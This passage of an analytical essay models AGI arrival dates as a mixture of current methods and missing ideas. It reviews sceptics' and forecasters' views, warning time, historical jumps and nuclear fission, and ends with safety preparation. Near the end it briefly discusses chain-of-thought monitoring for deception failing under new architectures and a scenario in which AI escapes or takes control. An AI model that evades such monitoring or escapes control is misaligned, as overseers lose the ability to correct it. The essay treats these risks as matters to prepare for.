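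They think the real gain was probably lower, because staff overestimate the benefit and research also depends on compute. But the gain per point has been rising. If the newer claim of a jump from 6-fold to 12-fold were accurate and applied to all research effort, the threshold would be met as long as the new model was less than about five points ahead of the old one. That claim is too weak to settle the question, and METR's finding doesn't settle it either, because Anthropic's compute was still growing while its progress doubled.

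AI can also speed up one part of research and leave another part unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary steps. Suppose each step uses 1 unit of compute, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts that step's compute tenfold, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Even if the step needed no compute, the total would still be 1 unit, so the process can never become more than twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and least with new architectures, where checking takes many.

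### Running experiments and choosing a direction

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of this question. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Claude had six days on each question, $3,000 to spend on its own use, and rented chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for a conference.

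Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging the machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's forecasters, since nine of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also came up with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had tried first.

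Their judgement was much worse. Both agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, weak datasets and dropped them within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers weren't good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

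The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Neither model is now the strongest available, so newer ones may do better.

Other evidence on research judgement is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 language researchers in which AI-written research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by people. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But a highly rated proposal may still fail, and making a better decision within a project is easier than starting a new line of research.

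AI has done more impressive work in mathematics, though some of it is better verified than the rest. The Riemann proof has passed independent checks, but the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results it released in October, but the others could contain errors.

These proofs needed new ideas, so AI can evidently help to produce ideas when it has a precise target. People had already stated each problem and agreed on what would count as a solution, which nobody has done for AGI. Continual learning comes closer than most of the proposed missing ideas, since researchers can measure how much a system improves with experience. An agent could try thousands of changes to a training method and keep those that raised the score. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI built for such narrow optimisation might stumble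 on an efficient way to update weights during deployment, even if it were not good at making major breakthroughs.

Whether faster experiments would find the missing idea depends largely on whether someone has already proposed it. Suppose there are 100 plausible proposals, one of which works, and researchers can test ten a year. They would find it in about five years on average. With enough chips, AI agents that ran the tests ten times as fast would cut this to about six months. But if there is only a 50% chance that the right proposal is on the list, faster testing cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. To raise it further, a person or an AI would have to think of new proposals.

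Scott Alexander and LeCun have both suggested that many of the necessary ideas already exist. If so, AI's engineering ability could matter a great deal. But the shortage of compute would still limit the search. If a proposal's advantage appears only in large models, as it did with the Chinchilla rule, each test takes a lot of compute, and ten times as many artificial researchers could not run ten times as many tests.

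## What arrival dates follow if a new idea is needed?

Nobody knows for certain whether AGI needs a new idea, so a forecast has to allow for both possibilities. A forecaster can estimate the chance of AGI by some date if current methods are enough, estimate it again if they aren't, and weight each estimate by how likely that case is. The result is called a mixture. If p is the probability that current methods are enough, the chance of AGI within T years is

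p × F(T) + (1 − p) × G(T − L)

F(T) is the chance that AGI arrives within T years if current methods are enough. G(t) is the chance that someone finds all the missing ideas within t years. L is the scale-up lag, the time between having the last idea and using it at full scale. If the lag is three years, an idea found in year eight isn't used at full scale until year 11, so only ideas found in the first seven years count toward a ten-year forecast.

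### A worked example

Suppose that p is 0.3 and that, if current methods are enough, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036. This case contributes 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points, to the overall chance of arrival in that period.

In the other case, suppose that AGI needs one idea with probability 0.5, two in sequence with probability 0.3, and three in sequence with probability 0.2. Each idea has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and the lag is three years. The formulas for ideas in sequence give a 50.3% chance of finding one idea in seven years, 15.6% for two and 3.4% for three. The average is

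0.5 × 50.3% + 0.3 × 15.6% + 0.2 × 3.4% ≈ 31%

and the whole forecast is 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.31, or about 45%.

In this example, someone who is sure that current methods will fail sets p to 0, which lowers the ten-year probability by about a third, to 31%, and puts the median date around the end of 2042. In 2022, Marcus and Scott Alexander gave odds on AGI needing a paradigm shift that imply a p of 0.1 for Marcus and 0.4 for Alexander. With the other inputs unchanged, the ten-year probability would be 35% for Marcus and 50% for Alexander.

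### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance within ten years, p = 0.3 | Chance within ten years, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 31% |
| Hazard rate halved to 0.05 | 35% | 16% |
| Hazard rate doubled to 0.2 | 61% | 53% |
| Lag halved to 1.5 years | 49% | 36% |
| Lag doubled to 6 years | 37% | 18% |
| Exactly one idea needed | 59% | 50% |
| Exactly three needed | 26% | 3% |

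The hazard rate affects the forecast about twice as much as the lag does. The number of ideas needed matters at least as much as the hazard rate, and nobody has a good way to measure either. Halving p lowers the forecast from 45% to 38%, and doubling it raises the forecast to 60%, so p has almost as much effect as the hazard rate. If the hazard rate grows by 20% a year because more people or AI systems join the search, the forecast rises from 45% to 64%.

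Over a shorter period the lag matters much more. With p at 0, the chance of AGI within five years is 10%. Halving the lag raises this to 16%, nearly as much as doubling the hazard rate, which raises it to 18%. Doubling the lag reduces it to zero.

The passage of time is also evidence about p. People who think current methods are enough mostly expect AGI soon, so each year without it counts against them. In the example, if 2036 ends without AGI, the probability that current methods are enough falls from 0.3 to

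(0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.11

and the forecast for the following decade depends almost entirely on missing ideas.

### LeCun, Marcus and Chollet in the same form

None of the three sceptics has published a forecast in this form, but each has supplied some of the inputs. LeCun repeated his view of p in September 2026, telling an audience in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to intelligence like ours, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The table marks which inputs each man has stated and which are inferred from his other remarks. The last three rows assume that current methods fail, the lag is three years and the search starts in 2027.

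| Input | LeCun | Marcus | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that current methods are enough | about 0 (stated, without a number) | 10% (stated in 2022) | about 0 for LLMs (stated in 2024, without a number) |
| What is missing | hierarchical world models and a configurator (stated) | symbolic reasoning, stored knowledge and cognitive models (stated) | program synthesis (stated) |
| Ideas needed, in sequence | 2 (inferred) | 3 (inferred) | 1 (inferred) |
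| Hazard rate | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Scale-up lag | not stated | not stated separately | not stated separately |
| His own date for AGI | 2034 or later (stated) | after 2029 (inferred from his bets) | about 2030 (stated) |
| Median if the hazard rate is 0.35 | 2035 | 2038 | 2032 |
| Median if the hazard rate is 0.1 | 2047 | 2057 | 2037 |
| Median if the hazard rate is 0.02 | 2114 | 2164 | 2065 |

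The three men agree that LLMs alone won't reach AGI, but the medians range from the early 2030s to the 2160s. Most of that range comes from the hazard rate (the yearly chance of finding the missing idea), which none of them has stated.

The rate of 0.35 fits Chollet's own date. If three of the five years he allowed in 2025 are lag, two remain for finding the idea, and a median wait of two years requires a hazard rate of ln 2 / 2, or 0.35. That is about five times the average pace of the landmarks on Alexander's list. (The table gives 2032 because it starts the search two years later.) Chollet could reply that he already has the idea and that all five years are for engineering. The hazard rate then wouldn't apply to him, and his forecast would depend on whether program synthesis works.

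If two ideas are missing, LeCun's stated minimum of a decade, counted from 2024, fits any hazard rate below about 0.24. Marcus's statements fit almost any rate, because he has only said when AGI won't arrive. The inferred number of ideas could easily be wrong too. For example, the pieces Marcus considers missing might be found in parallel, or he might count some of them as already supplied by the software around today's models.

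### Does a new paradigm mean a delay?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this puts AGI far off. He uses Lindy's law to estimate a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. He thinks this estimate is cautious, because the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier science and AI will soon add to the workforce.

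ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on the transformer, appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander says most of that time was spent scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". If somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

He also expects the change to come when LLMs stall, because companies have little reason to risk money on a replacement while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs do stall, he expects companies to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress to resume from where LLMs stopped. If he is right, the best forecast is to extrapolate LLM progress, even for someone who thinks that LLMs will never reach AGI.

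In the mixture, existing data centres shorten the lag and ideas held in reserve shorten the wait. Reducing the lag from three years to one raises the ten-year chance only from 45% to 50%. If the lag instead stays at three years, but there is a 50% chance that everything missing is already in reserve and that companies can identify it within a few months, the ten-year chance rises to 70%. Alexander's case therefore depends much more on the reserve of ideas than on the data centres.

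Sceptics have reason to doubt the reserve of published ideas. LeCun's hierarchical design took his own group four years to get working, mostly in simulation. An idea can be in print for years without anybody knowing how to make it work, and a few months of testing by a company in trouble may not change that. There is also a tension in Alexander's argument, because if companies won't pursue alternatives until LLMs stall, most of the search begins only then. In the worked example, delaying the search by three years has the same effect as adding three years of lag, and lowers the forecast to 37%. The delay would probably be partial, since LeCun's and Silver's companies have already started searching.

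### How long is the scale-up lag?

The history of the transformer supports Alexander's argument less well than he suggests. The transformer paper came out in June 2017, GPT-3 in June 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the first three years went to scaling. The 29 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT went much more to other work, especially training on human feedback, which made the model follow instructions. This method would still have had to be developed if data centres had been sitting idle. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes it as a separate entry in 2022.

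Scaling up a new architecture takes time even when the chips already exist. The largest runs now use over two million times as much compute as the original transformer. A company would be unlikely to make that jump at once, because training often goes wrong in new ways at larger sizes and a failed run at the largest size costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If each run were 30 times larger than the last and took six months to prepare, run and study, the company would need four or five runs, or a little over two years. Three years would therefore be a reasonable guess for a new architecture.

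The new paradigm might also be a poor fit for the chips and data companies already have. Their chips are designed to multiply large tables of numbers, which suits any neural network, including LeCun's JEPAs, which already use transformers. A system that spends most of its time searching through symbolic programs would gain less from those chips. LeCun's approach may instead run short of data, since recordings of robots acting are far scarcer than ordinary video.

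Sceptics can go further and argue that the lag should be measured from a new idea to AGI, rather than to ChatGPT, since the transformer hasn't produced AGI after nine years. With a nine-year lag, the worked example gives 27% if p is 0.3 and 5% if p is 0. But those nine years include the wait for later ideas, such as reasoning training, which the mixture already counts when it allows for two or three ideas. Counting that wait again as lag would make the forecast too pessimistic.

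Smaller ideas spread faster. For example, two Chinese companies matched o1 about four months after its preview. A reasonable rule is to expect a lag of months for an idea that changes how companies train existing models, and two to five years for one that replaces those models. Continual learning could be either kind of idea.

### What the dated forecasts imply

The best recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which questioned a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters between 20 April and 11 May. Its definition of AGI is strict in some ways. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey asked whether most of the panel would agree that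 such a system exists.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. (This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

These figures closely resemble the answers of someone who is sure an idea is missing. With p at 0, a hazard rate of 0.05 and the other inputs as in the worked example, the mixture gives 23%, 43% and 63% for the same years. The panel's experts needn't hold that view, since other combinations of inputs can produce a similar curve. But a typical expert doesn't expect current methods to reach this standard within a decade.

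The same survey also shows that the experts have been slow to keep up with progress. When AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. However, current methods do best on software tasks, so this error is better evidence about F, the curve for current methods, than about the wait for a new idea.

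Forecasts also vary widely with definitions and wording. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. It also cites an aggregate of prediction markets and forecasting sites that gave a 50% chance by 2030.

| Who forecast | When | Middle date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition |
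| Combined forecasting sites | late 2025 | 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2026 | December 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | January 2026 | January 2035 |
| Expert panel | spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Demis Hassabis | autumn 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who work together at the AI Futures Project, define AGI as a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, and it later moved out to 2030. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in April 2025. News reports have misstated some of these changes. For example, Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026)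 gives Kokotajlo's January median as 2034, more than three years later than the date in his own record.

Their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecast dates slightly earlier. It mainly concerns an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version of the calculation, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. He puts the automated coder at a speed-up of 20, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

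This calculation has no term for a missing idea. It also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with nothing such as government limits to slow it. An automated coder could arrive on schedule even if AGI needs a breakthrough, and would then raise the hazard rate by speeding up experiments.

Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. In December 2025 he gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. A mixture typically has this shape, with a cluster of early dates for the case where the trend continues and a long tail for the case where it doesn't. In its 2023 review of forecasts, Epoch AI likewise interpreted long tails as worlds in which AGI requires several unforeseen breakthroughs.

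The most pessimistic forecasts multiply probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* requires a series of steps, including a new reinforcement learning method that lets AI avoid learning in sequence as people do, which it gives a 40% chance. Multiplying many such numbers produces a tiny total, but the estimate holds only if every step is necessary. One commenter doubted that the reinforcement learning step is, because people can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, so an AI that learned at a human pace would still have time before 2043. The mixture would give less than 1% by 2043 only if p were nearly zero and each idea took about 700 years on average.

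At the other end, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he is "70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years, as quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). By his looser standard, AGI would handle almost any intellectual task done on a computer, but its abilities would remain uneven.

Forecasts have also moved together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the forecasters it tracks moved their date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Hassabis's forecast changed especially fast. In February 2026 he said five to ten years and called the inconsistency of current systems the biggest obstacle (Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*). In April he still listed continual learning among the unsolved problems.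 By the autumn his date was 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The article attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents. He has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously.

His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, also thought in May that AI still lacked the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs (The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026)). If they are right about the gaps, a date before 2030 leaves very little time for a scale-up lag. A forecast of even odds of AGI by the end of 2029 leaves three years. With a three-year lag, an idea found from 2027 onwards would come too late to help, so current methods would have to supply the whole 50%. If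 the lag is one year, p is 0.5, and current methods have an 80% chance of succeeding in time if they are enough, even odds require a hazard rate of only 0.11 for a single missing idea. Hassabis's date is therefore compatible with a missing idea only if companies can put that idea to use within about a year.

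## How much warning would there be if one idea were the last obstacle?

Warning time is the time between the first clear sign that AGI is near and its arrival, and it can be short even after a long wait. If the only obstacle is an idea that nobody has had yet, there could be very little warning even if a forecast that puts AGI in the 2040s is right.

If the hazard rate is constant, the time already spent waiting does not help predict how much longer the wait will last. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that the idea arrives in the next 12 months stays at 9.5% until someone has it.

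If one idea were the last obstacle, warning could begin only once someone had the idea. It would therefore last no longer than the time needed to scale the idea up, which is probably between a few months and five years. The warning would be shorter still because people need time to recognise that the idea matters. If scaling up took three years and nobody outside the field saw the idea's importance for the first two, they would have one year of warning.

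If several ideas are missing, the arrival of each one is also a warning that AGI is closer. If each idea has a hazard rate of 0.1 per year and AGI follows the last one by three years, the chance of AGI within ten years is about 16% while two ideas in sequence are missing and rises to 50% when only one is. But people could use this warning only if they knew how many ideas were left. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, predicts that they still won't know after the next breakthrough.

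### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky's title comes from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish held the students back more than doubt about whether there was a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone hears it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment.

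Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no "fire alarm", a signal that everyone accepts as a warning, because people can always dispute the signs. When a computer does something impressive, they may conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as many did after Deep Blue won at chess. Researchers tend to say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it, when their own work stops feeling difficult, or when AI seems truly intelligent to them. Yudkowsky thinks all three signs would come too late.

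Most people also know less than the leading project does. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Anyone who knew less than the Wrights had even less reason to expect it so soon. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One said that a robot would not put away dishes without breaking any, and the other said that no system would reach 80% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Within months a new method had reached about 70% on that test.

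His historical examples are people whose pessimism proved wrong, and he admits that others said "fifty years" and were right. The examples show that an expert's doubt is weak evidence of a long wait, but not that the wait is short. He also expected that saying AGI was ten years off would become acceptable only very shortly before it arrived. Hassabis and Brockman now openly give dates within a few years, so either AGI is close or he was too pessimistic about what people would be willing to say.

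Those public forecasts mostly concern extensions of current methods. If LLMs stall, people may remember the forecasts as a false alarm and pay less attention when somebody finds the missing idea.

### A small group with a few chips

Steven Byrnes, who argued that LLMs can't acquire continual learning by imitation, describes a scenario with almost no warning in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and that the human brain proves possible. The cortex has about 100 million similar repeating units, and the instructions for building it fit in a small genome. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Researchers have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has produced a simulation with much practical use.

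Byrnes guesses that once somebody understands this algorithm, training a human-level system will take a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He expects developers to use about ten H100 chips. Each can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten would need about 23 days, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks.

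Byrnes also expects the new method to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. LLMs became useful early because they imitate text that people have already written. The new kind of system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing itself. Until it could do things LLMs can't, few people outside the field would notice it or spend money on it. After that, Byrnes thinks it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons much better and faster than people in almost every field. His upper limit for this stage is two years, in which a team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work. At the lower limit, a system would start doing things LLMs can't and then reach superintelligence in a single training run, all within about a week.

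AGI would then arrive before anyone had released a product based on the new method. Byrnes puts AGI's arrival between 2030 and 2050 but stresses that nobody knows. Even if the wait is long, his scenario would give two years or less of warning.

Byrnes doesn't defend the compute estimate in the essay, and says it rests on his opinions about what the brain computes. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved despite a large prize, perhaps because an elegant proof is hard to find. He expects LLMs to help researchers find the new method only in the way ordinary tools such as Google do. If LLMs instead do much of the work, outsiders may at least see research speed up beforehand.

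### Why the idea might arrive gradually

The most detailed reply beneath Byrnes's essay argues that a weaker, less efficient version of the new method would come first. Developers would probably combine it with LLMs and train it on human data, so it would improve on existing systems gradually. The first version to match people might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. In that case, only a big company could build it, and more than a year would pass before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

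The reply also estimates how much compute separates a skilled human from a strongly superhuman system. On a scale where one standard deviation (SD) is a typical difference between people, it puts the skilled human at 2 SD above the median and the superhuman system at 7.5 SD. Based on AlphaZero, which gained 2 to 4 SD for every tenfold increase in compute, the reply estimates that crossing this 5.5 SD gap takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For future AI, it forecasts a gain of only about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase. At that rate, crossing the gap takes 4.6 tenfold increases, or about 40,000 times as much compute.

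The amount of warning depends heavily on how much compute the first version of the new method needs. If Byrnes is right about 2 × 10²² FLOP, 40,000 times as much is 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only several times more than today's largest runs. Companies could do most of that scaling almost at once in their existing data centres. If the first version already needed a run as large as today's biggest, they would have to build more data centres or find better algorithms to scale it up, and the rest of the world would have years of warning.

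History suggests that the first system built on the missing idea would be poor. According to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an AI Impacts post, the first version of a major technology is almost always terrible, because its inventors give up everything else to make it work at all. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser while his competitors were pursuing more practical and more difficult designs. In the post's discussion, its author argues that lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over older light sources as nuclear weapons had over older explosives. The first laser was still not very useful, because building another was cheap and nobody had to get the first one right.

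By that reasoning, Byrnes's cheap training runs make a series of bad early versions more likely, though these might not warn the public. Byrnes agrees that the new method will at first run only toy demonstrations or have a few niche uses, but he expects nearly everyone to ignore it then. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* hopes that such systems will "learn badly before they learn well", so that people can watch one improve and take the danger seriously.

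Rivals would also copy the idea, as two Chinese companies did within about four months of the o1 preview. Copying would make it less likely that one group gets far ahead, and more people would learn that something had changed. But it would shorten the warning, because more groups would be racing to improve the method. If the algorithm stayed secret, a careful developer with a long lead could slow down for testing, though Byrnes thinks this would add months at best, and outsiders would learn nothing in the meantime.

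### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the best systematic evidence on sudden technological progress. Grace's team at AI Impacts collected 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, they asked how many years of progress at the old rate it represented. Ten events clearly jumped more than a century ahead.

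Explosives show how the measure works. Over about a thousand years, the power of the best explosive, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, an increase of another 11 doublings that would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old pace.

About 32% of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than a century of progress. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the team chose many of the trends after somebody suggested that they had jumped. The two AI trends were smooth. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier image-recognition systems, and computer chess stayed close to its trend.

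A sudden jump in performance can sometimes be predicted. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. This would have surprised anyone who tracked only crossing times, but it could have been predicted from the increasing range of aeroplanes. A new AI method could overtake LLMs in the same way, after improving for years on tests that few people follow.

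In other cases, the first discovery gave warning of more to come. Theory seemed to rule out superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. A related material passed 90 kelvin the following year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. One surprising result from a new AI method would therefore be a reason to expect more soon.

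### Nuclear fission

Nuclear fission is the closest example of a technology that lacked a single idea. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". At the time, physicists split atoms by firing particles at them, and so few particles hit their targets that the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ atoms would have split, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

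Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 but didn't know which element would sustain one. Enrico Fermi had bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome that year and had probably split it without realising. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. Within three months, groups in New York and Paris had shown that the splitting released extra neutrons.

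In 1939, Fermi still thought there was only a 10% chance that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that a 10% chance is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Szilard had nine years of warning, and physicists who followed the 1938 discovery of fission had four. Most other people learned of the possibility in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

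People inside the project could see success coming. They measured k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. When k is below 1, each starting neutron leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons before the reaction dies out. That is about 8 when k is 0.87, roughly the value in Fermi's first test structure in 1941, and 100 when k is 0.99. At 1 the reaction sustains itself. Purer materials pushed k upwards, and as the Chicago reactor grew, Fermi's team used the rising neutron count to predict which layer of graphite and uranium would start it.

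Nobody has an equivalent of k for AGI. Researchers can track test scores, but no known score marks the point at which a system becomes generally intelligent. Physicists could also calculate the energy released by fission almost as soon as they discovered it, but the inventors of a new learning algorithm might not know what it could do at full scale.

In other respects, the comparison with fission makes a sudden arrival look too likely. A lump of uranium below the critical mass doesn't explode at all, but abilities such as memory and planning seem to come in degrees. Nuclear weapons are also the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are terrible. Their designers had to work quickly, in secret and with very scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before the first test.

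That scarcity also gave the world more time than Byrnes's scenario would. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and much of its work went into making enough uranium and plutonium. An AI developer whose new algorithm ran on ten ordinary chips would not face that delay.

### What to do before the idea arrives

Much current safety research could lose its value under a new architecture. For example, developers look for signs of deception in the chains of thought that reasoning models write in ordinary language. LeCun's proposed system would plan with lists of numbers, so there might be no text to read. Byrnes points out that testing before release would also become less reliable if AI learned continually, because a system could fail a test and work out the answer later. He doubts that AI built on the new method could help much with safety research, since he expects that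 a system capable of that work could more easily invent superintelligence.

Rules based on training compute have a similar weakness. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human lifetime's worth of compute is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. The table applies that price to three possible sizes for the first human-level system.

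| Size of the training run | FLOP | Approximate cost | Above the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 | No |
| A human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 | No |
| 1,000 human lifetimes | 3 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Yes |

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, which partly closes the gap. But officials would first have to know about the model, and the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. In Byrnes's scenario, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and it would probably escape or take control before anyone sold it. A compute threshold would still be useful if he is wrong about efficiency.

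Some measures would help whether the idea arrives suddenly or gradually:

- requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, whatever the size of the training run
- keeping official experts who follow AI research outside LLMs, so that somebody is watching the equivalent of the aeroplanes
- writing and rehearsing procedures for testing an unfamiliar system in isolation
- securing important computer systems against attack by any kind of AI.

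Byrnes wants researchers to work on the safety of brain-like AI now, because they can already study brains. He is less hopeful about slowing its development. Ordinary researchers do the relevant work on small models and publish it, and some of them can present a campaign against LLMs as support for their own alternatives.

A long expected wait is a better reason to choose this work carefully than to put it off. In Yudkowsky's retelling, Stuart Russell pointed out that people who learned that aliens would land in thirty years would start preparing today. The comparison is a little unfair, because the aliens have a known arrival date and researchers don't know what a future AI will be like. Early work could be wasted, and later researchers will have better tools.

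Suppose that preparation takes m years and the scale-up lag is L years. To be ready in time, people who start after a delay of d years need the idea to stay undiscovered for d + m − L years. With a constant hazard rate r, the chance of that is

exp(−r × (d + m − L))

The table assumes that preparation takes eight years and the lag is three.

| Average wait for the idea | Start now | Start in five years | Start in ten years | Start when the idea appears |
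|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (r = 0.1) | 61% | 37% | 22% | 0% |
| 50 years (r = 0.02) | 90% | 82% | 74% | 0% |

If the average wait is 50 years, a five-year delay lowers the chance of being ready by only eight percentage points, which might be worth it if the time produced much better methods. Waiting for a sign fails in both rows, because preparation takes longer than the warning lasts. Nobody knows which row is right, and *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. Long projects that suit many kinds of AI, such as training safety researchers, should therefore begin first, while work that depends on the details of one architecture can wait until somebody has a plausible design to study.
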